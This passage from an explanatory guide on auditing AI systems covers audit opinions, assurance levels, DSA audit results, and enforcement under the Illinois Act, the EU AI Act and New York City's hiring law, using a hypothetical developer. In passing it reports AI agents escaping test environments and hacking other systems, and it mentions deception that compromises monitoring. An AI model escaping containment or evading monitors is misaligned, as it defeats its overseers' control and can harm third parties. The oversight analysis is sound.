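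Auditors have few outside rules to judge these controls against. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), from the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection among the gaps in how Britain handles AI. Where the law sets no deadline, the auditor can check whether Larkfield meets its own, such as reviewing every report of self-harm within 24 hours, and say whether that deadline is reasonable.

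### Testing for illegal images

An auditor can't test every hazard by asking the model for harmful material. If Larkfield added an image generator, an auditor who got it to produce a sexual image of a child during a test could be committing a crime. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that companies are legally blocked from testing for such images, extreme pornography or intimate images of people who haven't consented, or face significant legal risk if they do. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) explains that testers could commit an offence even if they created an image inadvertently.

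Auditors of text-only chatbots can face the same problem. British law also bans possessing written guidance on sexually abusing children, so an auditor who got a chatbot to write some could be breaking the law.

Section 111 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State create a legal defence for authorised testers, who could include AI developers and child protection charities. The government can attach conditions to an authorisation, withdraw it and charge fees to cover its costs. It can also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

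Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it protects a tester only once the Secretary of State has made regulations, with Parliament's approval, and authorised that tester. An auditor should confirm that both steps are complete before starting. The British defence gives no protection under another country's laws.

Authorised testing would also need unusual precautions. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that the government planned to set up a group of experts to work out how to keep illegal material from leaking and how to support researchers upset by what they see. Testing remains optional. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a minister, asked in early 2026 about making it a legal requirement, made no commitment but said that "no option is off the table".

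Without authorisation, the auditor can still examine many of the measures meant to prevent these images. It can check whether Larkfield scanned its training data against lists of known abuse images, as Thiel did with LAION-5B, and review how Larkfield handled past user reports. It can also compare Larkfield's safeguards with the protocol for developers described in UK AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, which the institute published with Thorn, a child safety organisation. The audit report should then state that nobody tested whether the model could produce the images.

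## Reaching a conclusion and reporting it

After the tests, Larkfield's auditor has four sets of results, along with notes on missing records, disputed answers and things it never got to see. The auditor has to decide what the evidence supports and how firmly to say it, knowing that most people will read only a page or two of the report.

### How much evidence is enough?

Audit risk is the chance that an auditor gives a wrong opinion. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs audits of large online platforms, requires auditors to estimate this risk before they choose their methods. Auditors consider how likely a breach is to begin with, how likely the company's own controls are to miss it, and how likely their own tests are to miss it.

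A textbook method estimates the risk of wrongly clearing a company by multiplying three probabilities. Suppose there is a 40% chance that chats from users who opted out get into Larkfield's training export, a 50% chance that Larkfield's checks miss them and a 10% chance that the auditor does. The chance of wrongly clearing Larkfield is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 2%. If Larkfield never ran those checks, the risk doubles to 4%, and the auditor has to search more thoroughly to bring it back down. The percentages are guesses, but the method leads auditors to search more thoroughly where a company's controls are weak.

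Professional standards also distinguish reasonable from limited assurance, a distinction that a guide from Ciferi traces to ISAE 3000. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states a positive opinion: "In our opinion, Larkfield did not train on the chats of users who opted out." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that Larkfield had trained on those chats. An auditor who had only read the opt-out policy and interviewed two engineers could truthfully write that, but many readers would take it as confirmation that Larkfield had not used the chats.

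Only material faults belong in the opinion, meaning those serious enough to change the judgement of someone relying on the audit. Even a small fault can be material. Fifty opted-out chats among ten million are only 0.0005% of the data, but they are material because Larkfield promised there would be none. The EU regulation's definition, as reproduced by Eurlexa, also covers faults that matter only in combination. When clinicians found 84 errors in 2,000 health answers, no single borderline mark decided the result, but four together did. If one batch of data has the wrong collection date and this affects none of the tests, the auditor can tell Larkfield and leave it out of the opinion.

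### Four kinds of opinion

Financial auditors choose between four opinions, which also suit an AI audit:

- An unqualified opinion means that the developer met the criteria in all material respects.
- A qualified opinion means that it met them except for a stated problem, or that the auditor could not check one material point.
- An adverse opinion means that the failures are so serious and widespread that an exception would not cover them.
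- A disclaimer means that the auditor could not get enough evidence to give an opinion, and that the gap could affect the whole conclusion.

An auditor can honestly disclaim an opinion when the evidence doesn't exist, but a developer can also benefit from a disclaimer by obstructing the audit. If Larkfield refused to let anyone search its training files, "we could not form an opinion" would look much better than the adverse opinion a search might have produced. The auditor should therefore report that Larkfield refused, what reason it gave and whether that reason was valid.

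### The AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can both offer "limited assurance" after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how closely the auditor looked and how much it relied on the company's own statements.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What a good result supports | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
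| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, internal scores, some documents | The system tested has no glaring problems | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, past incidents, staff interviews | The company's test results are genuine and it followed its own release rules | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
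| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Weights, all training data, any relevant system or member of staff | The company hid no large training run | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits even if it was trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

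Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. AAL-3 depends on reliable accounting for a company's computing power, and AAL-4 depends on hardware that can prove what it ran. They thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. AAL-4 is meant for problems like verifying an agreement between the US and China, and a health chatbot probably doesn't need it.

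Larkfield's audit is mostly at AAL-2, although its complete search of the training files goes further than the samples that level calls for. An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it, and should state that assumption in the report.

The level of assurance matters more when auditors find no breach than when they find one, because a single chat in the training files from a user who had opted out proves a breach at any level.

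### Larkfield's opinion

Suppose Larkfield released its chatbot in October 2027 and the auditor finished work early the next year. The opinion could read:

> We examined whether Larkfield kept four promises about the chatbot it released in October 2027. Larkfield broke its promise not to train on opted-out chats. We traced 300 of the 200,000 users who opted out before training and found chats from six of them in the training data. We estimate that Larkfield trained on the chats of about 4,000 such users (95% confidence interval: 1,400 to 8,600). We cannot confirm that at most 5% of health answers are wrong. Clinicians found errors in 84 of 2,000 answers, or 4.2% (3.3% to 5.1%). We also cannot confirm that the chatbot shortlists women at no less than 0.8 times the rate for men. It shortlisted 44 of 200 women and 60 of 200 men, a ratio of 0.73 (0.52 to 1.03). The evidence narrowly supports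 the promise on harmful answers. We found none in 3,000, so we are 95% confident that the rate was under 0.1%. This applies only to requests like those we sampled, not to deliberate attacks. We assumed that Larkfield was not trying to deceive us. Our conclusions on health answers, job rankings and harmful answers apply only to the version we tested.

The auditor reaches the same verdict on health answers and job rankings, but the evidence points in opposite directions. The chatbot's error rate is probably within the limit. If the true rate is 4.2%, a new sample of 5,000 answers would have nearly an 80% chance of confirming the promise. The best estimate for the hiring tool is below 0.8, so an employer already has reason to worry. Readers can see this difference only if the auditor publishes the figures.

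The auditor should give a separate opinion on each of Larkfield's promises, because none of the four standard opinions fits the company as a whole. "Larkfield kept its promises, except on opted-out chats" would be untrue, because the auditor couldn't confirm that Larkfield kept two of the other promises. An adverse opinion on everything would hide the fairly good result on harmful answers.

An overall score would be worse, because it would hide some failures however the measures were weighted. Suppose someone averages the share of correct health answers (95.8%), the selection ratio (73%), the share of harmless answers (100%) and the share of traced users whose chats stayed out of training (98%). Larkfield would get about 92%, which sounds excellent even though the company trained on thousands of people's chats after they had opted out. If the selection ratio rose to 80% next year and the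 share of opted-out users whose chats were used in training doubled to 4%, the score would rise to 93%.

### Published opinions under the Digital Services Act

The EU has three years of experience with published audit opinions from another field. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year. Most of these services are social networks, shops or similar. But according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and its search function will need independent audits too. The first designated services had about four months before the rules applied and another year before their audit reports were due. On that timetable,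 ChatGPT's first report would be due around the end of 2027.

For each legal obligation, the auditor can conclude "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", with reasonable assurance. The comments should not be about whether the company complied. If a company broke a rule for only part of the year, the report must say so. One negative conclusion normally makes the overall opinion negative.

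In the first round of Digital Services Act audits, in 2024, the reports on all 19 services except Wikipedia contained negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In 2025, 19 of 23 services got a negative overall opinion, according to *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) by KPMG, which audits some of the platforms itself. Stripchat's opinion was positive, Snapchat's was positive with comments, and Facebook and Instagram got no overall opinion. Only 6% of the conclusions on individual obligations were negative, down from 11% the year before.

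So the overall opinions are almost useless for comparing services. They make nearly every service look like a failure, and a platform that sent some notices late can get the same verdict as one that fails to protect children. Larkfield's 92%, by contrast, would hide a serious failure.

The fall in negative conclusions may partly reflect better compliance, but X's case shows that they can also become less common when a company changes auditors and the new one withholds conclusions. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only auditor in 2024 to give negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as risks to fundamental rights and public health. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations and hired another firm, BDO. BDO then withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating X (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*).

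BDO was following guidance from an industry group, which argues that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor hasn't seen. That is true, but an auditor can still give an opinion on the evidence it has and mention the investigation. If it gives no opinion, the public learns least about the obligations a regulator suspects a company of breaking. Auditors are also inconsistent. KPMG reports that open investigations led to a negative overall opinion for X in 2025 but to no overall opinion for Facebook and Instagram.

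Albert also found that auditors mostly checked whether platforms had the right procedures and paperwork for managing systemic risks. At least three recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, without judging whether any particular feature should have had one. Researchers have struggled to work out what methods and evidence the auditors used, and KPMG agrees that the reports described tests inconsistently.

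Some of the weakness comes from the rules. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) highlights benchmarks that the platforms defined themselves. Under the European Commission's regulation, auditors should base their criteria on the company's benchmarks. If the company meets a benchmark that the auditor has doubts about, the conclusion should be "positive with comments", so a platform can set itself an easy benchmark and still pass.

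The third round was still incomplete on 1 December 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines the Commission published in 2025. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row and rejected its reasons for refusing site-wide age checks. Outside guidelines probably make such a verdict easier to defend, though FTI was stricter than its competitors even before the guidelines existed.

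### What the public should see

Under the Digital Services Act, a company sends the full audit report to the European Commission and a national regulator, and must publish a version within three months of receiving the report from its auditor. Commission guidance allows redactions only to protect confidential information, the security of the service, public security or users. The company must black out the text visibly rather than delete it. It must also justify each redaction to the regulators, and an unjustified one can break the law.

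Larkfield could fairly redact the wording of an attack that still works, or details that might identify a user. It should not redact anything that would change a reader's conclusion. If it blacked out the estimate of 4,000 affected users, nobody could tell a small slip from a large one. The public version should always include:

- what the auditor examined and what it left out
- any access that Larkfield refused or restricted, and why
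- the size and source of each sample, and how the auditor graded it
- every material failure, including those Larkfield has since fixed
- Larkfield's reply

Illinois will require some of this for audits of catastrophic risk. The auditor should also sign the public version and add a note if it considers a redaction misleading.

Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Employers that use Larkfield's ranking tool also need more detail than the public does, and could read the complete hiring results under a confidentiality agreement.

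Larkfield should see a draft so that it can point out mistakes. If it can show that one of the six users opted out only after training began, the auditor should change the figure to five. If it wants to replace "broke its promise" with "has room to improve", the auditor should refuse. Publishing a list of the changes Larkfield asked for, and which ones the auditor accepted, would discourage the company from asking for softer wording.

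A developer's reply is worth publishing even when it is unhelpful. Platforms must respond to their auditors' recommendations in an "audit implementation report", and X (2025) does so obligation by obligation. After its first audit, X explained in its implementation report why it would not act on FTI's findings about systemic risk. The explanation was weak, but readers could at least see that X had refused.

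### When a conclusion lapses

An audit opinion describes a system that may soon change. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how people access the system. If a condition stops holding, the conclusion should automatically be suspended until the auditor has reviewed the change. Certificates in information security and aviation work similarly. But nobody has yet agreed on how large a change to an AI system must be to trigger a suspension.

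Three of the four conclusions about Larkfield, those on health answers, job rankings and harmful answers, would stop applying if it released a new model. A weaker filter would affect the conclusion on harmful answers most, and a new clinical guideline can immediately make health answers wrong. An employer that shortlists 5% of applicants instead of 20% can't rely on a selection ratio measured at 20%. The finding that Larkfield trained on opted-out chats will remain true, but it doesn't show whether the next model has the same fault.

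The chatbot's error rate can rise because people use it differently, even if Larkfield doesn't change the model. The chatbot got 14% of dose questions wrong, but its overall error rate was 4.4% because only a fifth of its health questions were about doses. If a pharmacy chain starts recommending it and that share rises to 30%, the overall error rate will rise to 5.6%, which is over the promised limit.

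Larkfield may not notice such a shift, or may be reluctant to report it. The auditor should therefore give each conclusion about the chatbot's behaviour an end date, perhaps a year away, and keep a public page showing whether it is current, under review or lapsed. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could run a page like this for the whole industry. If Larkfield mentions the audit in an advertisement, it should state which version was tested and link to that page.

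## Making the findings enforceable

Larkfield's auditor has found that the company trained a model on the chats of about 4,000 users who had opted out. Retraining the model without those chats could cost $60 million. If the audit leads to nothing worse than a week of bad press, Larkfield may well leave the model as it is.

For a finding to change what a developer does, a law or contract must first oblige the developer to undergo the audit. The report must then reach someone who has the authority to act on it and who sets a deadline for correcting the fault. Finally, someone must check whether the developer has corrected the fault, and a developer that hasn't must pay a penalty larger than the cost of the correction. The table shows how many of these steps each of four schemes completes.

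| Step | Illinois Act | White House accord | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | New York City hiring law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to undergo an audit | Yearly from 2028 | Voluntary pledge | No general duty, but the European Commission can evaluate a model | Yearly, for employers |
| Recipient with authority | Attorney General, who gets a redacted copy | None outside the company | The Commission | None; the employer posts a summary online |
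| Deadline to correct | None | None | Case by case | None |
| Recheck | Next year's audit, if it covers the same fault | None | The Commission can evaluate again | Next year's audit |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | None | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1,500 a day for a missing audit, nothing for a bad result |

### What Illinois can fine

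The Illinois General Assembly attached fines to five failures by a large frontier developer:

- It doesn't publish or send a document that the Act requires, or the document falls short of the requirements.
- It makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its own framework.
- It has no independent audit.
- It doesn't report a critical safety incident, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone.
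- It doesn't comply with its own framework.

Ignoring the auditor's recommendations is not on the list. Suppose the auditor reports that Larkfield's head of safety cannot delay a launch, and recommends granting that power. Larkfield has to publish the report within 30 days, but it doesn't have to act on the recommendation. If its framework had promised that the head of safety could delay a launch, the Attorney General could seek a fine for breaking that promise. If the framework was vague on this point, there might be no violation to fine. A vague framework therefore reduces a developer's legal risk as well as its workload.

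Only the Attorney General, not the people harmed, can sue under the Act. The Attorney General has to work from a redacted report, though employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents can supply some of the missing information. The Act protects them if they report a violation, and the developer cannot use a contract to stop them.

The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the Act covers, with revenue just over $500 million, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and for a company with revenue of $10 billion, it is 0.01%. If finishing a promised safety test would delay a launch by a month and cost $20 million in sales, skipping the test would be cheaper even if a $3 million fine were certain. The Act leaves open whether a six-month breach is one violation or several, and a court's ruling on that could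 change these sums a great deal.

The Act leaves duties and remedies under other laws in place, so the audit may matter more in cases brought under those laws than in cases brought under the Act. The law firm Cooley, which advises technology companies, warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. If a report showed that Larkfield knew about a fault in March and did nothing until September, a lawyer for someone hurt in June would want to use it as evidence.

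### The White House accord and the European Commission

The White House accord can't be enforced directly because its pledges are voluntary. The companies agreed on their deadlines with a government task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, as Stan reports, but only each company's own board committee is due to review compliance. The accord might still have some indirect force, because American consumer protection law prohibits deceptive claims. A company that advertised an audit it never had could face legal action.

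The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model through an API or its source code. If it finds a breach, it can require the developer to comply, restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of turnover. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, that is up to $300 million, a hundred times the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing access, so a developer can't safely avoid a bad finding by obstructing the evaluation.

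The first real test of enforcement may be close. In October, Euronews reported that the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after the companies' agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission might be able to withdraw a model from sale but not punish the developer for what happened during testing.

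The Commission's powers also do little for Larkfield's users. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models cover matters such as documentation, copyright and systemic risk, but set no limit on wrong health answers. National privacy regulators handle cases involving opted-out chats and can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover under the GDPR.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has required bias audits of commercial algorithms for longer than any other place. Since July 2023, the city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) has required employers to have certain automated hiring and promotion tools independently audited every year. The auditor calculates selection ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

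For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for the results on 391 employers' websites in late 2023. The students searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

The other 380 didn't necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of a tool is covered, and outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gives to a score. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. When an audit is missing, nobody outside the company can tell whether the employer has broken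 the law or never had to follow it, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 selection ratios in the reports were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the students began searching.

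Hiding a poor result can be rational. At $1,500 a day, fines for a missing audit total at most $547,500 a year. If an employer thinks it has a one in 20 chance of getting caught, the expected cost is about $27,000. Publishing a ratio of 0.6, by contrast, gives rejected applicants evidence they could use in a lawsuit. A good ratio also brings no legal benefit under the city's law, which sets no pass mark. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, employers need not act on the result under the city's guidance, but ignoring it could still be risky under the state's anti-discrimination law.

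Even a published ratio can hide unfairness in one type of job. The city's official example pools applicants from several employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises this pooling because it blurs differences between jobs and between employers.

### Why the city found so little

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department looked at 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The staff also called the city's 311 helpline with test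 complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

The department received two complaints over the whole period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). Lost calls explain only some of this. If three-quarters of all complaints never reached the department, people would have made about eight in two years, in a city with millions of workers. The main reason is probably that rejected applicants rarely know that a tool scored them and cannot tell whether the law covers it.

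The 32 companies had already published audits, so even a perfect review of them would have missed any employer that published nothing. Checking only employers that publish audits also gives an employer another reason not to publish one.

Accounts differ on whether the department could investigate without a complaint. Wright and colleagues say the law gave it no power to do so. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the Comptroller found that it could but rarely did. The Comptroller's view is more convincing, since the department didn't need a complaint to review those 32 companies.

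The department was also short of money and expertise. The commissioner at the time told the city council that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better and to get technical advice from the city's technology office. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, or to set up a process for finding violations that didn't rely on complaints.

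The department's attitude may have changed since then. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes the arrival of Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC. The mayor has since given the department more money, more staff and a research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), which advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. A bill introduced in May 2026 would create an AI oversight office inside the department, with an online complaint form and the power to recommend enforcement but not to impose fines. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in October Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws. These changes could fix the lost calls and the shallow reviews, but employers would still decide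 for themselves whether the law applies to them.

The law has had some effect. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found that some employers had stopped using the tools even without enforcement. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it no longer used them for jobs in the city. No one knows whether applicants are better off, because the human recruiters who took over are not audited.

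A law for developers could avoid the worst of this by basing its coverage on what a tool is for. Wright and colleagues recommend covering any system that scores or ranks job seekers, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result, and publishing all the reports in one place. Larkfield's ranking tool would then need an audit whether an employer followed its rankings or only glanced at them.

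### Remedies that regulators have used

Regulators have already punished false claims about AI and the use of unlawful training data, mostly in cases that did not start with an audit. Those cases show what regulators could do when an audit finds similar problems.

In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting text written by AI. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but the FTC said that independent testing had found 53% on general text, barely better than chance. The final order bars Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence and requires it to keep that evidence, tell customers about the case and report to the FTC on its compliance. It doesn't impose a fine. A similar order against IntelliVision concerned claims that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. Larkfield could expect this sort of order if it advertised "95%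 of health answers correct" when the true figure was 90%.

The closest precedent for opted-out chats is the FTC's case against Everalbum, a photo storage company. The FTC accused it of misleading users about facial recognition and of keeping photos it had promised to delete when people deactivated their accounts. The 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms built from data its app had collected from children without their parents' permission, and paid a $1.5 million penalty.

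Deleting the model is a far stronger remedy than a fine. If the FTC treated Larkfield the same way, the company would lose a model that cost $60 million to pre-train, and would have nothing to gain by delaying. But both cases involved fairly narrow products. A regulator might hesitate to delete a chatbot with millions of users because of 4,000 people's chats, and Larkfield would certainly argue that the remedy was disproportionate. A reasonable compromise would be to let the chatbot run until a set date while Larkfield trains a replacement, with a large penalty for each day it runs past that date.

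These remedies also depend on who runs the agency. In December 2025 the FTC cited the administration's AI policy when it set aside an order it had made a year earlier against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews.

A 2024 settlement in Texas gives auditors a direct role. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general found that this was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and was not fined, but for five years it must either explain how it defines and calculates such figures or have an independent auditor substantiate them. To support the original claim at 95% confidence, an auditor would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. Few companies could pay doctors to check that many, which is a good reason not to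 advertise such a low rate.

Italy's privacy authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, but OpenAI appealed and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The authority had concluded, among other things, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not been open enough with users. It had also ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, at nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period. By the time of the ruling, three years had passed since the authority first blocked ChatGPT in Italy, and OpenAI had replaced the models in question several times. A regulator that expects an appeal needs evidence that will last that long, including the saved model, the training logs and the auditor's working papers.

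### Buyers, insurers, courts and release dates

Where regulators are weak, a large customer may be able to do more. US federal agencies are already supposed to include contract terms that let them drop a vendor that won't correct a biased model. A hospital group that pays Larkfield $4 million a year could require a yearly audit, hold back $800,000 if health answers fail, and release the money once they pass a recheck. This requires no new law, and nobody has to prove harm. But people who use the free chatbot have no contract to negotiate, and a small clinic has little bargaining power.

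Insurers could charge developers less if they do well in an audit. Suppose cover costs Larkfield $2 million a year, or $1.2 million if an auditor confirms its error rate. The saving would pay for much of the audit. But insurers have few past claims from which to set prices, and some would rather not cover the risk at all. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Insurers also care only about losses they might have to pay for. A wrong dose could lead to a large claim, but a user whose chat ended up in the training data might never find out, so insurance would do little to enforce the opt-out promise.

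Lawsuits can address faults that regulators ignore. Burrows describes traditional civil rights law as one of the few existing tools for holding automated hiring systems to account. But as the federal government retreats from disparate impact rules, employers will have less to fear from publishing a bad selection ratio. More of them may publish one, though the published ratio will also have less effect. Lawsuits also come after the harm, and they work best when a few people have each lost a lot. If 4,000 users each lost a little privacy, none of them would have much reason to sue alone.

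The most direct way to enforce audit findings is to make an audit a condition of release. Vietnam requires audits and independent testing of high-risk AI systems before deployment and after significant changes, according to Cooley. This gives developers a strong reason to cooperate, because each day of delay costs them money, not the regulator. But it also puts pressure on the auditor. If a launch worth $20 million a month depends on the auditor's approval, the developer will press for it daily, so the auditor's independence matters even more. The condition also has to apply at the right time, which for opted-out chats is before pre-training starts.

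For Larkfield, a regulator could combine several of these measures. The regulator would receive the unredacted report on the same day as the company. Larkfield would have 30 days to tell affected users and remove their chats from its files, and a year to replace the model. The auditor would then trace a fresh sample of users. If Larkfield missed the final deadline, it would pay $500,000 a day, and the total would exceed the $60 million cost of retraining after about four months.

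### Do penalties make companies hide evidence?

New York's unpublished audits suggest that they can, and so does lawyers' advice. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside counsel review their bias audits under legal privilege, which can keep communications between lawyer and client out of court. Cooley advises developers to review the role of privilege in their audits. Neither recommendation is improper, and a company that finds and fixes its faults in private may still help its users. But a developer could also use a private trial audit to learn what to keep out of the official one.

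Penalties should make hiding a fault more expensive than reporting it. Suppose the penalty for a serious fault is $10 million, or $2 million if the company reports it and fixes it within 90 days, with another $20 million for concealing it. A company that hides the fault and has a 20% chance of getting caught faces an expected cost of $6 million, so reporting is cheaper. If the chance is only 5%, the expected cost falls to $1.5 million and hiding is cheaper. Larger penalties for concealment help, and so do measures that make discovery more likely, such as surprise repeat checks, protection for whistleblowers and a ban on deleting records. The developer should also have no say over whether the regulator sees the report, unlike in New York, where the employer that got the bad result was responsible for publishing it.

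Wright and colleagues raise the idea of a safe harbour, which would protect employers from some liability when they publish an audit. That seems reasonable for a limited time and for faults that a company corrects. A permanent safe harbour would go too far, because Larkfield could publish a selection ratio of 0.6 every year and never correct it.

### Can a passed audit become a shield in court?

Passing an audit can help a developer defend itself in court, and California's SB 813 is partly meant to have this effect by letting courts treat an audit as relevant evidence. Some credit is fair, because a developer that paid for a thorough audit has taken more care than one that didn't. This credit also gives developers a reason to volunteer for audits. But a judge or jury may give a passing result more weight than the audit deserves. PwC, for example, gave Facebook's privacy controls a clean report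 for the period of the Cambridge Analytica affair.

A court should let a developer rely on an audit only for what the auditor tested. Suppose Larkfield's health answers pass an audit next year, with an overall error rate of 4%, and a user is then hospitalised after the chatbot gives a wrong dose. Before accepting the audit as a defence, the court should find out whether the user had the version that the auditor tested, whether Larkfield withheld anything from the auditor, and what the auditor reported about doses. If the auditor reported that the chatbot got 14% of dose questions wrong, the audit is good evidence for the user, because it proves that Larkfield knew about the problem.
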